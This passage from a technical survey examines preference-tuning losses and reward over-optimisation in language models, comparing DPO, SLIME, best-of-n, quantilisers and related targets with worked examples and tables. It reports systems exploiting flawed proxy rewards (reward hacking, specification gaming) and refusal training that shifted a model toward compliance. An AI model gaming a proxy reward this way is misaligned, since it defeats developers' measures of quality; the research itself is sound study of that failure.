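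This experiment shows that the causes proposed earlier (long responses, conflicts between training examples and limited model capacity) are not necessary. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO on a single pair would always make the preferred response more likely. A language model instead computes an internal vector for the prompt and scores every word by how well that word's vector matches it. Suppose the word vectors lie on a single scale, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Training the model to prefer No to Never pushes the prompt's vector in the direction of No minus Never, which is +1. This raises the score of No relative to Never, as intended, but it also raises the score of Yes relative to both.

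For longer responses, what matters is how far the gradients of the two log-probabilities overlap. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that in a small training step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

a_w · |g_w|² − a_l · (g_w · g_l)

A small gradient step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to a_w|g_w|² − a_l(g_w·g_l), where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, and a_w and a_l are the weights that the loss places on them. The first term comes from raising the preferred response's probability, and the second comes from lowering the rejected response's. DPO and IPO give both responses equal weight, so the preferred response becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l exceeds |g_w|². If the gradients have a cosine similarity of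 0.8, this happens once g_l is more than 1.25 times as long as g_w. Chen and colleagues report that the similarity is usually positive in practice, since both responses are fluent answers to the same prompt.

### Similar pairs cause the most displacement

Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from their analysis to find harmful pairs in advance. To compute it, they sum the model's internal vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses as similar. On UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while simpler measures of similarity did not.

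They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using refusals as the preferred responses. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop.

This suggests that using preferred responses only slightly better than the rejected ones is risky if responses close in quality also have very similar text. That might help explain why Xiao and colleagues got such a poor result when they paired the best of 400 samples with another very good one. But they didn't measure similarity, and two responses with nearly equal rewards may have little else in common. Best-versus-worst pairs can cause problems too, since Gui and colleagues saw IPO's responses lengthen when they used them.

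### Adding a supervised term

The most common remedy is to add −λ log π(yw | x) to the loss, where λ is a small positive number, as BoNBoN does in effect. This term always pushes the preferred response up, but it also changes the target, because DPO's push on a pair fades as the margin grows and the supervised push doesn't. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight falls from 0.05 before training to 0.0007 at a margin of 50, so a supervised term with λ = 0.01 starts out weaker than DPO and ends up about 15 times as strong. Long training then becomes mostly imitation of the preferred responses. That suits a developer whose preferred responses are the best of many samples, but not one whose preferred responses are worse than the model's own, which is the case APO-down is designed for.

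In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding a supervised term to the loss worked less well than removing the similar pairs. They recommend choosing pairs with clear differences rather than relying on the loss to repair the damage.

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a gentler version for models that answer questions about images. It adds the term −log σ(β log[π(yw | x)/π0(yw | x)]), whose push weakens once the preferred response is more likely than it was under π0. On a test of whether answers invent things that aren't in the picture, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.96 out of 6 with the full method and 2.28 with DPO. But the full method also trains on pairs of images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the added term contributed.

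### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine three terms and use no initial model in the loss:

- a supervised term that raises the preferred response
- a penalty that grows quickly when the probability of a word or word fragment in the rejected response falls below about 29%
- a margin term that drops to zero once the average log-probability of the preferred response's words exceeds that of the rejected response's by 1.5

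The penalty keeps training from suppressing ordinary language. A rejected response usually contains correct grammar and some correct reasoning, and suppressing the whole response could make the model less fluent.

Three small models were given supervised training on a third of UltraFeedback, then preference-tuned on the rest. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score out of ten, followed by the Arena-Hard score.

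| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 4.56, 7.5 | 5.40, 32.1 | 4.71, 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92, 11.1 | 5.30, 39.0 | 5.15, 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22, 7.6 | 5.72, 25.8 | 5.03, 0.7 |
| SLIME | 5.49, 9.7 | 5.93, 39.8 | 6.15, 13.1 |

After tuning, all three models scored highest on MT-Bench with SLIME. On Arena-Hard, SLIME did not clearly improve on DPO, which did better on Llama, and the differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty of one to two points. When Afanasyev and Iov removed the supervised term, Gemma's MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Removing the penalty on rejected words lowered it only to 5.74. Most of the benefit on MT-Bench therefore seems to depend on the supervised term, the familiar part of the loss.

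Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's poor scores to falling likelihoods, but this is a guess because they didn't report any model's likelihoods. They also tried five values of SLIME's exponent on the benchmarks they used for the comparison, but only one setting each for DPO and SimPO. They acknowledge that SLIME has seven settings to tune and that they tested only small models on one dataset.

### Rebalancing the two responses

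Chen and colleagues keep the original loss and change only the weights, a_w and a_l. From their equations, the preferred response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise when

ρ · R ≤ a_w/a_l ≤ R/ρ

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, assumed positive, and R is the length of the rejected response's gradient divided by that of the preferred one's. With ρ = 0.8 and R = 1.5, the ratio of weights has to lie between 1.2 and 1.9. DPO's ratio is 1, so both responses become less likely. With R = 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and DPO makes both more likely.

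Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two parts of the gradient during training to bring the ratio into this range. It works with existing losses, including DPO. They report that, across several losses and model sizes, it usually kept the probability of the preferred response from falling, and that it improved benchmark results in several settings, but not all.

The equations describe one small step on one pair, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they predict a whole training run. Chen and colleagues also accept that preserving the preferred response isn't always best. The method would be counterproductive for a developer whose preferred responses are worse than the model's own. Rescaling also changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, so even perfect training may no longer lead to the solution that DPO shares with RLHF.

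The table compares what each loss does when the preferred response is the best of n samples and when it is only slightly better than the rejected one, such as the better of two samples.

| Loss | Best of n preferred | Slightly better response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitates it, with best-of-n as the optimum | Imitates it, with best-of-2 as the optimum for winners of two draws |
| DPO | Widens the margin without limit if it always wins, and may make it less likely | Does the same if it always wins, with a greater risk of displacement if the texts are similar |
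| IPO | Aims at a margin that the developer fixes | Aims at the same margin, however small the difference in quality |
| BoNBoN | Aims at a margin that grows with n, and also imitates the response | For n = 2, aims at a margin of 1 and imitates the winner |
| SLIME | Keeps raising its probability, but stops widening the margin at a fixed gap | Does the same, even if the model's own responses are better |
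| DPO with reward calibration | Widens the margin while trying to keep its probability from falling | Does the same, even when the response should become less likely |

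## Does a higher target cause more reward over-optimisation?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the reward model always ranks responses correctly, which no real reward model does. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how tuning against a fixed reward model often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. A higher target can make this worse, because searching harder for high-scoring responses also finds more responses whose scores are too high.

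Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of the initial model's responses correctly but places the worst 1% above all the others. Best-of-n returns one of these overrated responses whenever its draws include at least one, which happens with probability

1 − 0.99^n

| n | Win rate according to the reward model | Overrated responses | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 2% | 65.7% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 9% | 82.4% |
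| 16 | 94.1% | 15% | 80.3% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 47% | 52.0% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 92% | 8.1% |

The true win rate peaks at n = 9 and drops below 50% at n = 69. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see steady progress throughout. The example is harsh because the overrated responses are also the worst ones, so the true win rate falls toward zero. If the reward model instead overrated a random 1% of responses and ranked those in no particular order, the true win rate would fall toward 50%.

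### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked its score from the gold model.

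With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and set the initial model's average gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. They depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on.

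The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Since the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the decline can take many more draws than the rise. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, it would return to its starting level at about five million draws. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero when the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

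Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the scores for up to 60,000 draws. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the initial model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the tuned model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

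One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, which brought the gold score back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score declines much more smoothly.

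Random noise in the reward model doesn't necessarily cause a decline. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected true reward by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

This is half a point when the two variances are equal. The true gain is smaller than the proxy gain but never becomes a loss. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

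Their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and a larger reward model, but not the gap between that larger model and what people want. Real tuning may therefore go wrong in ways these curves don't show.

### Why equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal risk

Best-of-n raised the gold score, and later lowered it, at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. Best-of-n stays close to the initial model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the model that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

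Some of that divergence is unrelated to reward. The divergence would increase even if a model changed its phrasing in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. But a very small, well-targeted change could alter the model's behaviour substantially.

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score. A developer who judged risk by KL divergence alone would have stopped reinforcement learning too soon.

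Risk can vary widely at a fixed divergence. In the 1% example, best-of-4 returns an overrated response 3.9% of the time, at a divergence of about 0.64 nats. We calculate that another model with the same divergence could return one 26% of the time, if it made overrated responses more likely and kept the other responses in their original proportions.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it acted much like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

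### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. SLiC's loss stops increasing the margin in log-probability once β times that margin reaches 1. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

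For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. A lower β, which means a higher target for DPO, allowed more divergence. Many of the loosely constrained 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two losses, and its largest model showed almost none. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately with every loss.

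The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the two kinds of training share a mechanism.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons determine. Suppose A beats B in one pair and B beats A in another. If A and B start out equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. A model that gives each of them half the time satisfies this, but so does one that almost always gives another response, D, which isn't in the data and might be excellent or terrible.

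They also trained a small network on a single comparison between two artificial sequences. Under all three losses, both sequences became less likely, while sequences outside the data gained substantial probability. This resembles the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in language models. In the summarisation experiment, the preferred responses became less likely during both the initial improvement and the later decline, so a developer can't decide when to stop training from a fall in their probability alone.

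The models still over-optimised when Rafailov and colleagues penalised length, so longer answers weren't the whole explanation either. Neither a model's training loss nor its accuracy at ranking pairs predicted its win rate.

These results concern how far training goes, not how good the preferred responses are. Xiao and colleagues got good results with the best of 400 samples, which suggests that better preferred responses don't necessarily cause over-optimisation.

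### Two verdicts on best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how far best-of-n can fall short of a better model, which they call the comparator. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between the proxy and true rewards over the initial model's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error over the responses it selects is at most nε². The average error is therefore at most

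√n · ε

With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.04 for n = 16 and 0.16 for n = 256. When n is small, however, best-of-n may never draw a response as good as the comparator's. The resulting loss shrinks roughly in proportion to C/n, where C measures how much more likely the comparator is, on average, to give its responses than the initial model is.

Huang and colleagues find that the best n balances these two drawbacks and guarantees a shortfall at most proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. A method that regularises its selection differently can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. If we also ignore constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the other method. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n cannot improve on the ε^(2/3) rate in the worst case.

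Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict because they start from different assumptions.

| | Mean-reward analysis (2025) | Win-rate analysis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | True win rate over the initial model |
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error of its scores | How often it misorders two responses |
| Best-of-n with the best choice of n | Can fall well short of the best method | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
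| Best-of-n with n too large | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

The measure of success matters most when a few rare responses are far better than the rest. Suppose one response in a million has a true reward of 1,000 and all the others have rewards between 0 and 10. A method that misses the rare response can lose 990 points of mean reward but almost nothing in win rate, because the next-best response beats nearly all the others. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier worst-case proofs rely on such rare, valuable responses.

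The two measures of error can also differ. Multiplying every proxy score by ten may greatly increase the squared error, but best-of-n still selects the same responses. If most responses are almost equally good, however, tiny errors can cause the reward model to misorder many pairs, even though the squared error is close to zero. Best-of-n may then have a poor win rate but lose very little mean reward.

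When responses are either right or wrong, win rate and mean reward are equivalent, and the two analyses agree. Huang and colleagues also show that best-of-n is close to optimal if the comparator's probability for any response is at most a fixed multiple of the initial model's. A modest comparator such as best-of-4 meets this condition with a multiple of four. The mean-reward result is therefore less of a concern for a developer who only wants to match such a model.

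Evaluations often use a stronger model as the opponent instead of the initial model. Sriraman and Block extend their guarantee to this case, but the part of the bound due to reward errors grows in proportion to how much more likely the opponent is than the initial model to give any response. The bound may therefore guarantee little when the opponent often gives responses that the initial model almost never would.

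### How much does the reward model matter?

Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-8,192, a target far higher than most developers would use. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, with each of four reward models. MMLU here means the mathematics and chemistry questions from a broad test of knowledge.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
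|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The same n lowered GSM8K accuracy with the weakest reward model and raised it with the other three. The MMLU decline is about as large as its reported uncertainty, so it may be due to chance. With OASST, GSM8K accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased, while the proxy reward kept rising.

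Larger reward models weren't always better, since Llama-RM beat ArmoRM on two of the three tests. All three tests have right and wrong answers, which is the case where a well-chosen n should work well according to both analyses. The tests are less informative about essays or advice, where quality can vary by degrees.

### When a few errors are enormous

How large the reward model's errors get can matter as much as how often they occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty without being any better than the initial model.

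Suppose the chance that the proxy reward has an error larger than t is 1/t. About one response in a million then has an error above a million. We calculate that a model could give such responses 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the initial model. Its mean proxy reward would rise by at least 10,000, although 99% of its responses would be the same as before.

Now suppose the chance of an error above t points is exp(−t), which is light-tailed. The one-in-a-million error is only 13.8 points, and giving responses with that error 1% of the time adds about 0.14 points to the mean. The penalty is still 0.08 nats. A tiny change to the model can therefore no longer produce an almost unlimited reward by making rare errors more common.

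A KL limit restricts how much the model's behaviour can change. At 0.08 nats, no more than about 20% of the probability can move from some responses to others. But the limit cannot ensure that the change is an improvement, because all of that probability may move to overrated responses.

Kwa and colleagues searched for the largest errors in existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors. For such errors, they prove that loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal model reach an arbitrarily high true reward. They caution that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, which are common in many real-world measurements.

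Light tails alone don't prevent a decline, though. In our 1% example, the true win rate collapses even if every error is smaller than some fixed amount, because the errors raise the worst responses to the top. The favourable result therefore can't apply to every pattern of light-tailed errors, and it is consistent with the declines Gao and colleagues observed.

### Do rank-based targets resist reward hacking?

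Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n distillation makes flaws in the reward model harder to exploit. We can test part of this conjecture by comparing, at the same KL divergence, how often different targets return responses that the reward model ranks in the top 1%. The last column assumes that the proxy rewards are normally distributed.

| KL divergence | Best-of-n | exp(cQ) | exp(reward/β) |
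|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 nats (n = 4) | 3.9% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| 1.84 nats (n = 16) | 14.9% | 15.7% | 34.1% |
| 3.17 nats (n = 64) | 47.4% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

If the reward model overrates exactly these responses, the two rank-based targets do much less damage at low divergence than ordinary reward reweighting. Most of this advantage is gone by n = 64.

Ranks give stronger protection against a single extreme score. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, except that the reward model gives one response in a million a score 100 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-4 returns that response at most four times in a million. Ordinary reweighting with the same KL divergence, 0.64 nats, returns it about 6% of the time. It also raises the average reward of the other responses by 0.11 standard deviations, compared with the 1.13 it would have achieved without the extreme score.

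So rank-based targets resist errors that make a score far too large. They don't protect against errors that put many responses in the wrong order, and the example at the start of this section uses only ranks.

The experiments provide only weak support for the conjecture. Sessa and colleagues measured J-BOND's progress with the proxy reward, which can't reveal over-optimisation. Amini and colleagues used a separate reward model, but variational best-of-n had no clear advantage over PPO at temperature 1. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on ordinary rewards reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n sampling. Neither comparison isolates the effect of using ranks, because the methods also differ in how they change the model.

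### Does stopping at a small improvement avoid the problem?

In the 1% example, a developer who stops at best-of-2 gets an overrated response 2% of the time and loses only one percentage point of win rate. But repeating best-of-2 with the same reward model eventually produces the same distribution as best-of-n with a large n, so small steps only delay the problem. Overrated responses make up 15% of the output after four rounds, 47% after six and 92% after eight.

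New comparisons can change this. Suppose the developer trains a new reward model on them before each round, and it again overrates 1% of the current model's responses but ranks the rest correctly. Most of the responses that the previous reward model overrated now lose their comparisons, so the share of overrated responses stays close to 2% no matter how many rounds the developer runs.

Gao and colleagues make a similar prediction from their reinforcement learning formula. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, each with a new reward model, the final gold score is

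d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The formula adds the gains from k separate rounds, so it predicts that ten rounds will achieve ten times the gain of one if each stops at its peak. It doesn't account for later rounds having less left to improve.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model over four rounds. They used proxy reward models with 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. In each round, they collected preferences for 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

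Over successive rounds, the reward models became more reliable, over-optimisation decreased and gold scores rose. But for most methods, the gains became smaller after three rounds, and every design tested still showed some over-optimisation after four. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked much better than the other ways of using the data.

They also varied where each round started. Restarting from the initial model was the most robust choice but left less flexibility for optimisation. Models that continued from the previous round, or from a blend of earlier models, often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

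Our example suggests one reason. After eight rounds with the original reward model, 92% of responses are overrated. If the developer then switched to a perfect reward model, both responses drawn in the next best-of-2 round would be overrated 85% of the time, so there would be nothing better to choose. It would take five rounds to bring the share of overrated responses below 10%. Restarting best-of-2 from the initial model with the perfect reward model would reduce it to 0.01% in one round.

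Wolf and colleagues used small models and simulated preferences, so the number of useful rounds may differ in practice. Their results still matter for the repeated forms of best-of-n described earlier, because J-BOND and WIND build each round on the last without retraining the model that judges the responses. Stopping early can limit over-optimisation, but the developer needs evidence from a source other than that model to know when to stop.

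## Can a target between the two limit over-optimisation?

Best-of-n's only setting, n, controls both how good a response it finds and how much it depends on the reward model's highest scores. Several other targets can limit that dependence without changing the number of draws. Researchers have mostly used them to choose among samples from a deployed model, although a developer could train a model toward the result.

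### Quantilisers

A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of the initial model's responses, ranked by reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a design for AI agents in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, described the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser in its 2015 announcement, *New paper*. At q = 100% the quantiliser is the initial model, and as q shrinks it approaches a model that always gives the top response. For our four responses and q = 40%, it gives D 62.5% of the time and C 37.5%.

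No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely, which limits the harm from flaws that the reward model misses. Let h(y) be the harm done by response y, which is never negative. Then

average harm = Σ π(y) · h(y) ≤ Σ (π0(y)/q) · h(y) = (average harm under π0)/q

At q = 10%, the quantiliser does at most ten times as much harm on average as the initial model. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which responses are harmful.

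The same argument applies, with a factor of n, to best-of-n and any other rule that returns one of n draws. Best-of-10 and a quantiliser with q = 10% therefore have the same bound. If the ranking is correct, the quantiliser has a win rate of 1 − q/2, or 95%, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10. But its KL divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. The quantiliser is the better choice for a developer who wants to limit the worst case, and best-of-n for one who wants to limit KL divergence.

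*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when the guarantee holds. If the reward model can overrate responses without limit but can underrate them only by a limited amount, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser. If it can underrate responses without limit but overrate them only slightly, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

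The bound is also only as good as the initial model, and it weakens quickly when harm depends on a series of choices. If some harm requires a particular sequence of ten responses, a quantiliser with q = 10% could make that sequence ten billion times as likely. Repeated tuning also weakens the bound. Three rounds that each keep the top 10% of the latest model's responses leave the top 0.1% of the original ones, so a response can become 1,000 times as likely, up from 10 times after one round.

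Carey trained quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Each task had a proxy reward that a system could exploit, for example by leaning forward instead of moving forward. The quantilisers scored higher on the true reward than reinforcement learning did on all three tasks. They substantially beat ordinary imitation on only one task, with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than it on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. None of the tasks involved a language model, but the training method carries over directly, since the optimum of supervised training on the top 10% of a model's samples is a quantiliser.

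### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and returns response i with probability

exp(r_i/λ) / Σ exp(r_j/λ)

where the sum runs over all n draws. When λ is close to zero, this is best-of-n, and when λ is very large, it is a random draw from the initial model. With λ fixed, extra draws bring the output closer to the RLHF solution, with λ in place of β, instead of raising the target.

The number of draws this takes depends heavily on λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from the RLHF solution to the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

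sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 14 draws at λ = 0.5 but about 55,000 at λ = 0.1.

Soft best-of-n also has a tighter limit on harm than best-of-n. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than

n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−1/λ))

times as likely. At λ = 0.5 this factor is 6.7 for 64 draws, and it never exceeds 7.4 however many responses the developer draws.

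Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret when the reward model is wrong. Regret is the gap in mean true reward between the method and the best possible response. The bound for best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any response. For soft best-of-n, it depends on an average of squared errors that gives extra weight to the large ones, and this average is smaller. Smoothing also adds some regret, which grows with λ, because the method sometimes passes over the best response. An intermediate λ can therefore give a smaller regret bound than best-of-n.

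A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the regret itself is smaller, and both bounds are very loose for language models. They multiply the error by 1/√p, where p is the initial model's probability of giving a top response. If p is one in a million and the error is 0.01, each bound is at least 10, although regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using a language model's judgments as the true reward. With a weak reward model, quality declined when n was large, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. They recommend plain best-of-n when the reward model is accurate.

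### Choosing n where the true reward peaks

A developer can also keep best-of-n and use evidence about the true reward to decide when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a method for this called HedgeTune. The developer samples responses from the initial model and scores each one twice, with the reward model and with a more trusted source, such as a larger model that would be too expensive to use every time. Best-of-n weights each response by nQ^(n−1), so these scores are enough to estimate the average true reward for any n. HedgeTune then looks for the n at which this average stops rising:

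∫ (true reward at Q) · (1 + n log Q) · Q^(n−1) dQ = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The average of log Q under best-of-n is −1/n, so this equation holds when the true reward and log Q are uncorrelated among the responses that best-of-n returns. At that point, a higher rank no longer indicates a better response.

The same method can set λ for soft best-of-n or μ for Best-of-Poisson, the version of best-of-n that makes μ + 1 draws on average. Best-of-Poisson makes no response more than μ + 1 times as likely as it was under the initial model, but randomising n does not itself prevent over-optimisation. In the paper's experiments, the true reward under Best-of-Poisson rose and then collapsed, as it did under best-of-n.

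HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem is stated for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but there is a counterexample. Suppose a response is good only if the reward model places it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then returns a good response 61% of the time at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000. The equation HedgeTune solves has two solutions here, and one of them is close to the worst choice of n. A developer should therefore check the estimated curve of true reward against n as well as the solution.

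One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the true reward altered so that it fell as the proxy reward rose within the top 5%. From about 50 draws onward, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ had a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. Another experiment used 44-million-parameter reward models trained on labels from a larger one, some with a quarter of the labels made wrong. Tuning n or λ reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline. When the reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting left the initial model unchanged.

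### Favouring typical responses

An overrated response may be unlike anything else the model would write. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, use this to detect suspicious winners. Their rule returns the response with the highest value of

reward + b · (average similarity to the n samples)

where b is a positive weight and similarity compares the meaning of two texts, as represented by a separate language model. When b is zero the rule is best-of-n, and when b is very large it returns the most typical response.

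Jinnai and colleagues also tried a variant with a KL-divergence penalty, but in most cases it did not improve on best-of-n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) also describes this variant. The probability of a single text is a poor guide to whether it is typical, because "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different responses.

Jinnai and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The three reward models they used correlated only weakly with the larger reward model that stood in for the true reward (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). The new rule did better than best-of-n in a wide range of settings. They also used it to build DPO pairs, and models tuned on these pairs outperformed those tuned on ordinary best-of-n pairs. This is further evidence that the preferred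 response doesn't have to be the highest-scoring sample.

The rule has no better guarantee against harm than best-of-n, since it also returns one of n samples. It penalises an excellent answer for being unusual, and it can't detect a flaw that most of the samples share.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues, whose negative result on best-of-n appeared in the previous section, propose a target that multiplies each response's original probability by

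max(0, (reward − t)/β)

where t is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses below the threshold drop out. Above it, the multiplier rises in a straight line with the reward, whereas in the RLHF solution it rises exponentially.

This target maximises mean reward minus β times the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (multiplier − 1)² over the initial model's responses. Squaring penalises large multipliers heavily, so a rare response needs an extremely high score to become common. In the earlier example, rewards were normally distributed and one response in a million was scored 100 standard deviations above the mean. At β = 1, with rewards measured in standard deviations, we calculate that this response becomes about 101 times as likely, or still only once in 10,000 responses. The mean reward of the other responses rises by 0.8 standard deviations. The RLHF solution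 returned the extreme response 6% of the time and raised the mean reward of the others by only 0.11 standard deviations.

To sample from this target, the developer draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate t. The developer then goes through a set of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one accepted. Once n is large enough, further draws don't weaken the guarantee. Ignoring constants, the shortfall in mean true reward from a better model is at most

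ε√C + βC + ε²/β

where ε is again the reward model's typical error and C again measures how far the better model is from the initial one. With ε = 0.01 and C = 4, the best β is 0.005, and the bound is 0.06. If β is ten times too large or ten times too small, the bound is 0.22. A developer rarely knows ε or C, so choosing β still takes some evidence about the true reward.

Huang and colleagues tested pessimistic selection on the same benchmarks as best-of-8,192, using four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. Pessimistic selection did better in eight of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but did not tune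 n for best-of-n.

### Comparing the targets on one faulty reward model

The table below uses the previous section's example, in which the reward model ranks the worst 1% of responses above all the others. It gives the setting that roughly maximises each target's true win rate. For soft best-of-n and pessimistic selection, we use quantiles as rewards and assume enough draws to reach the target.

| Target | Best setting | Overrated responses | True win rate |
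|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 9 | 8.6% | 82.4% |
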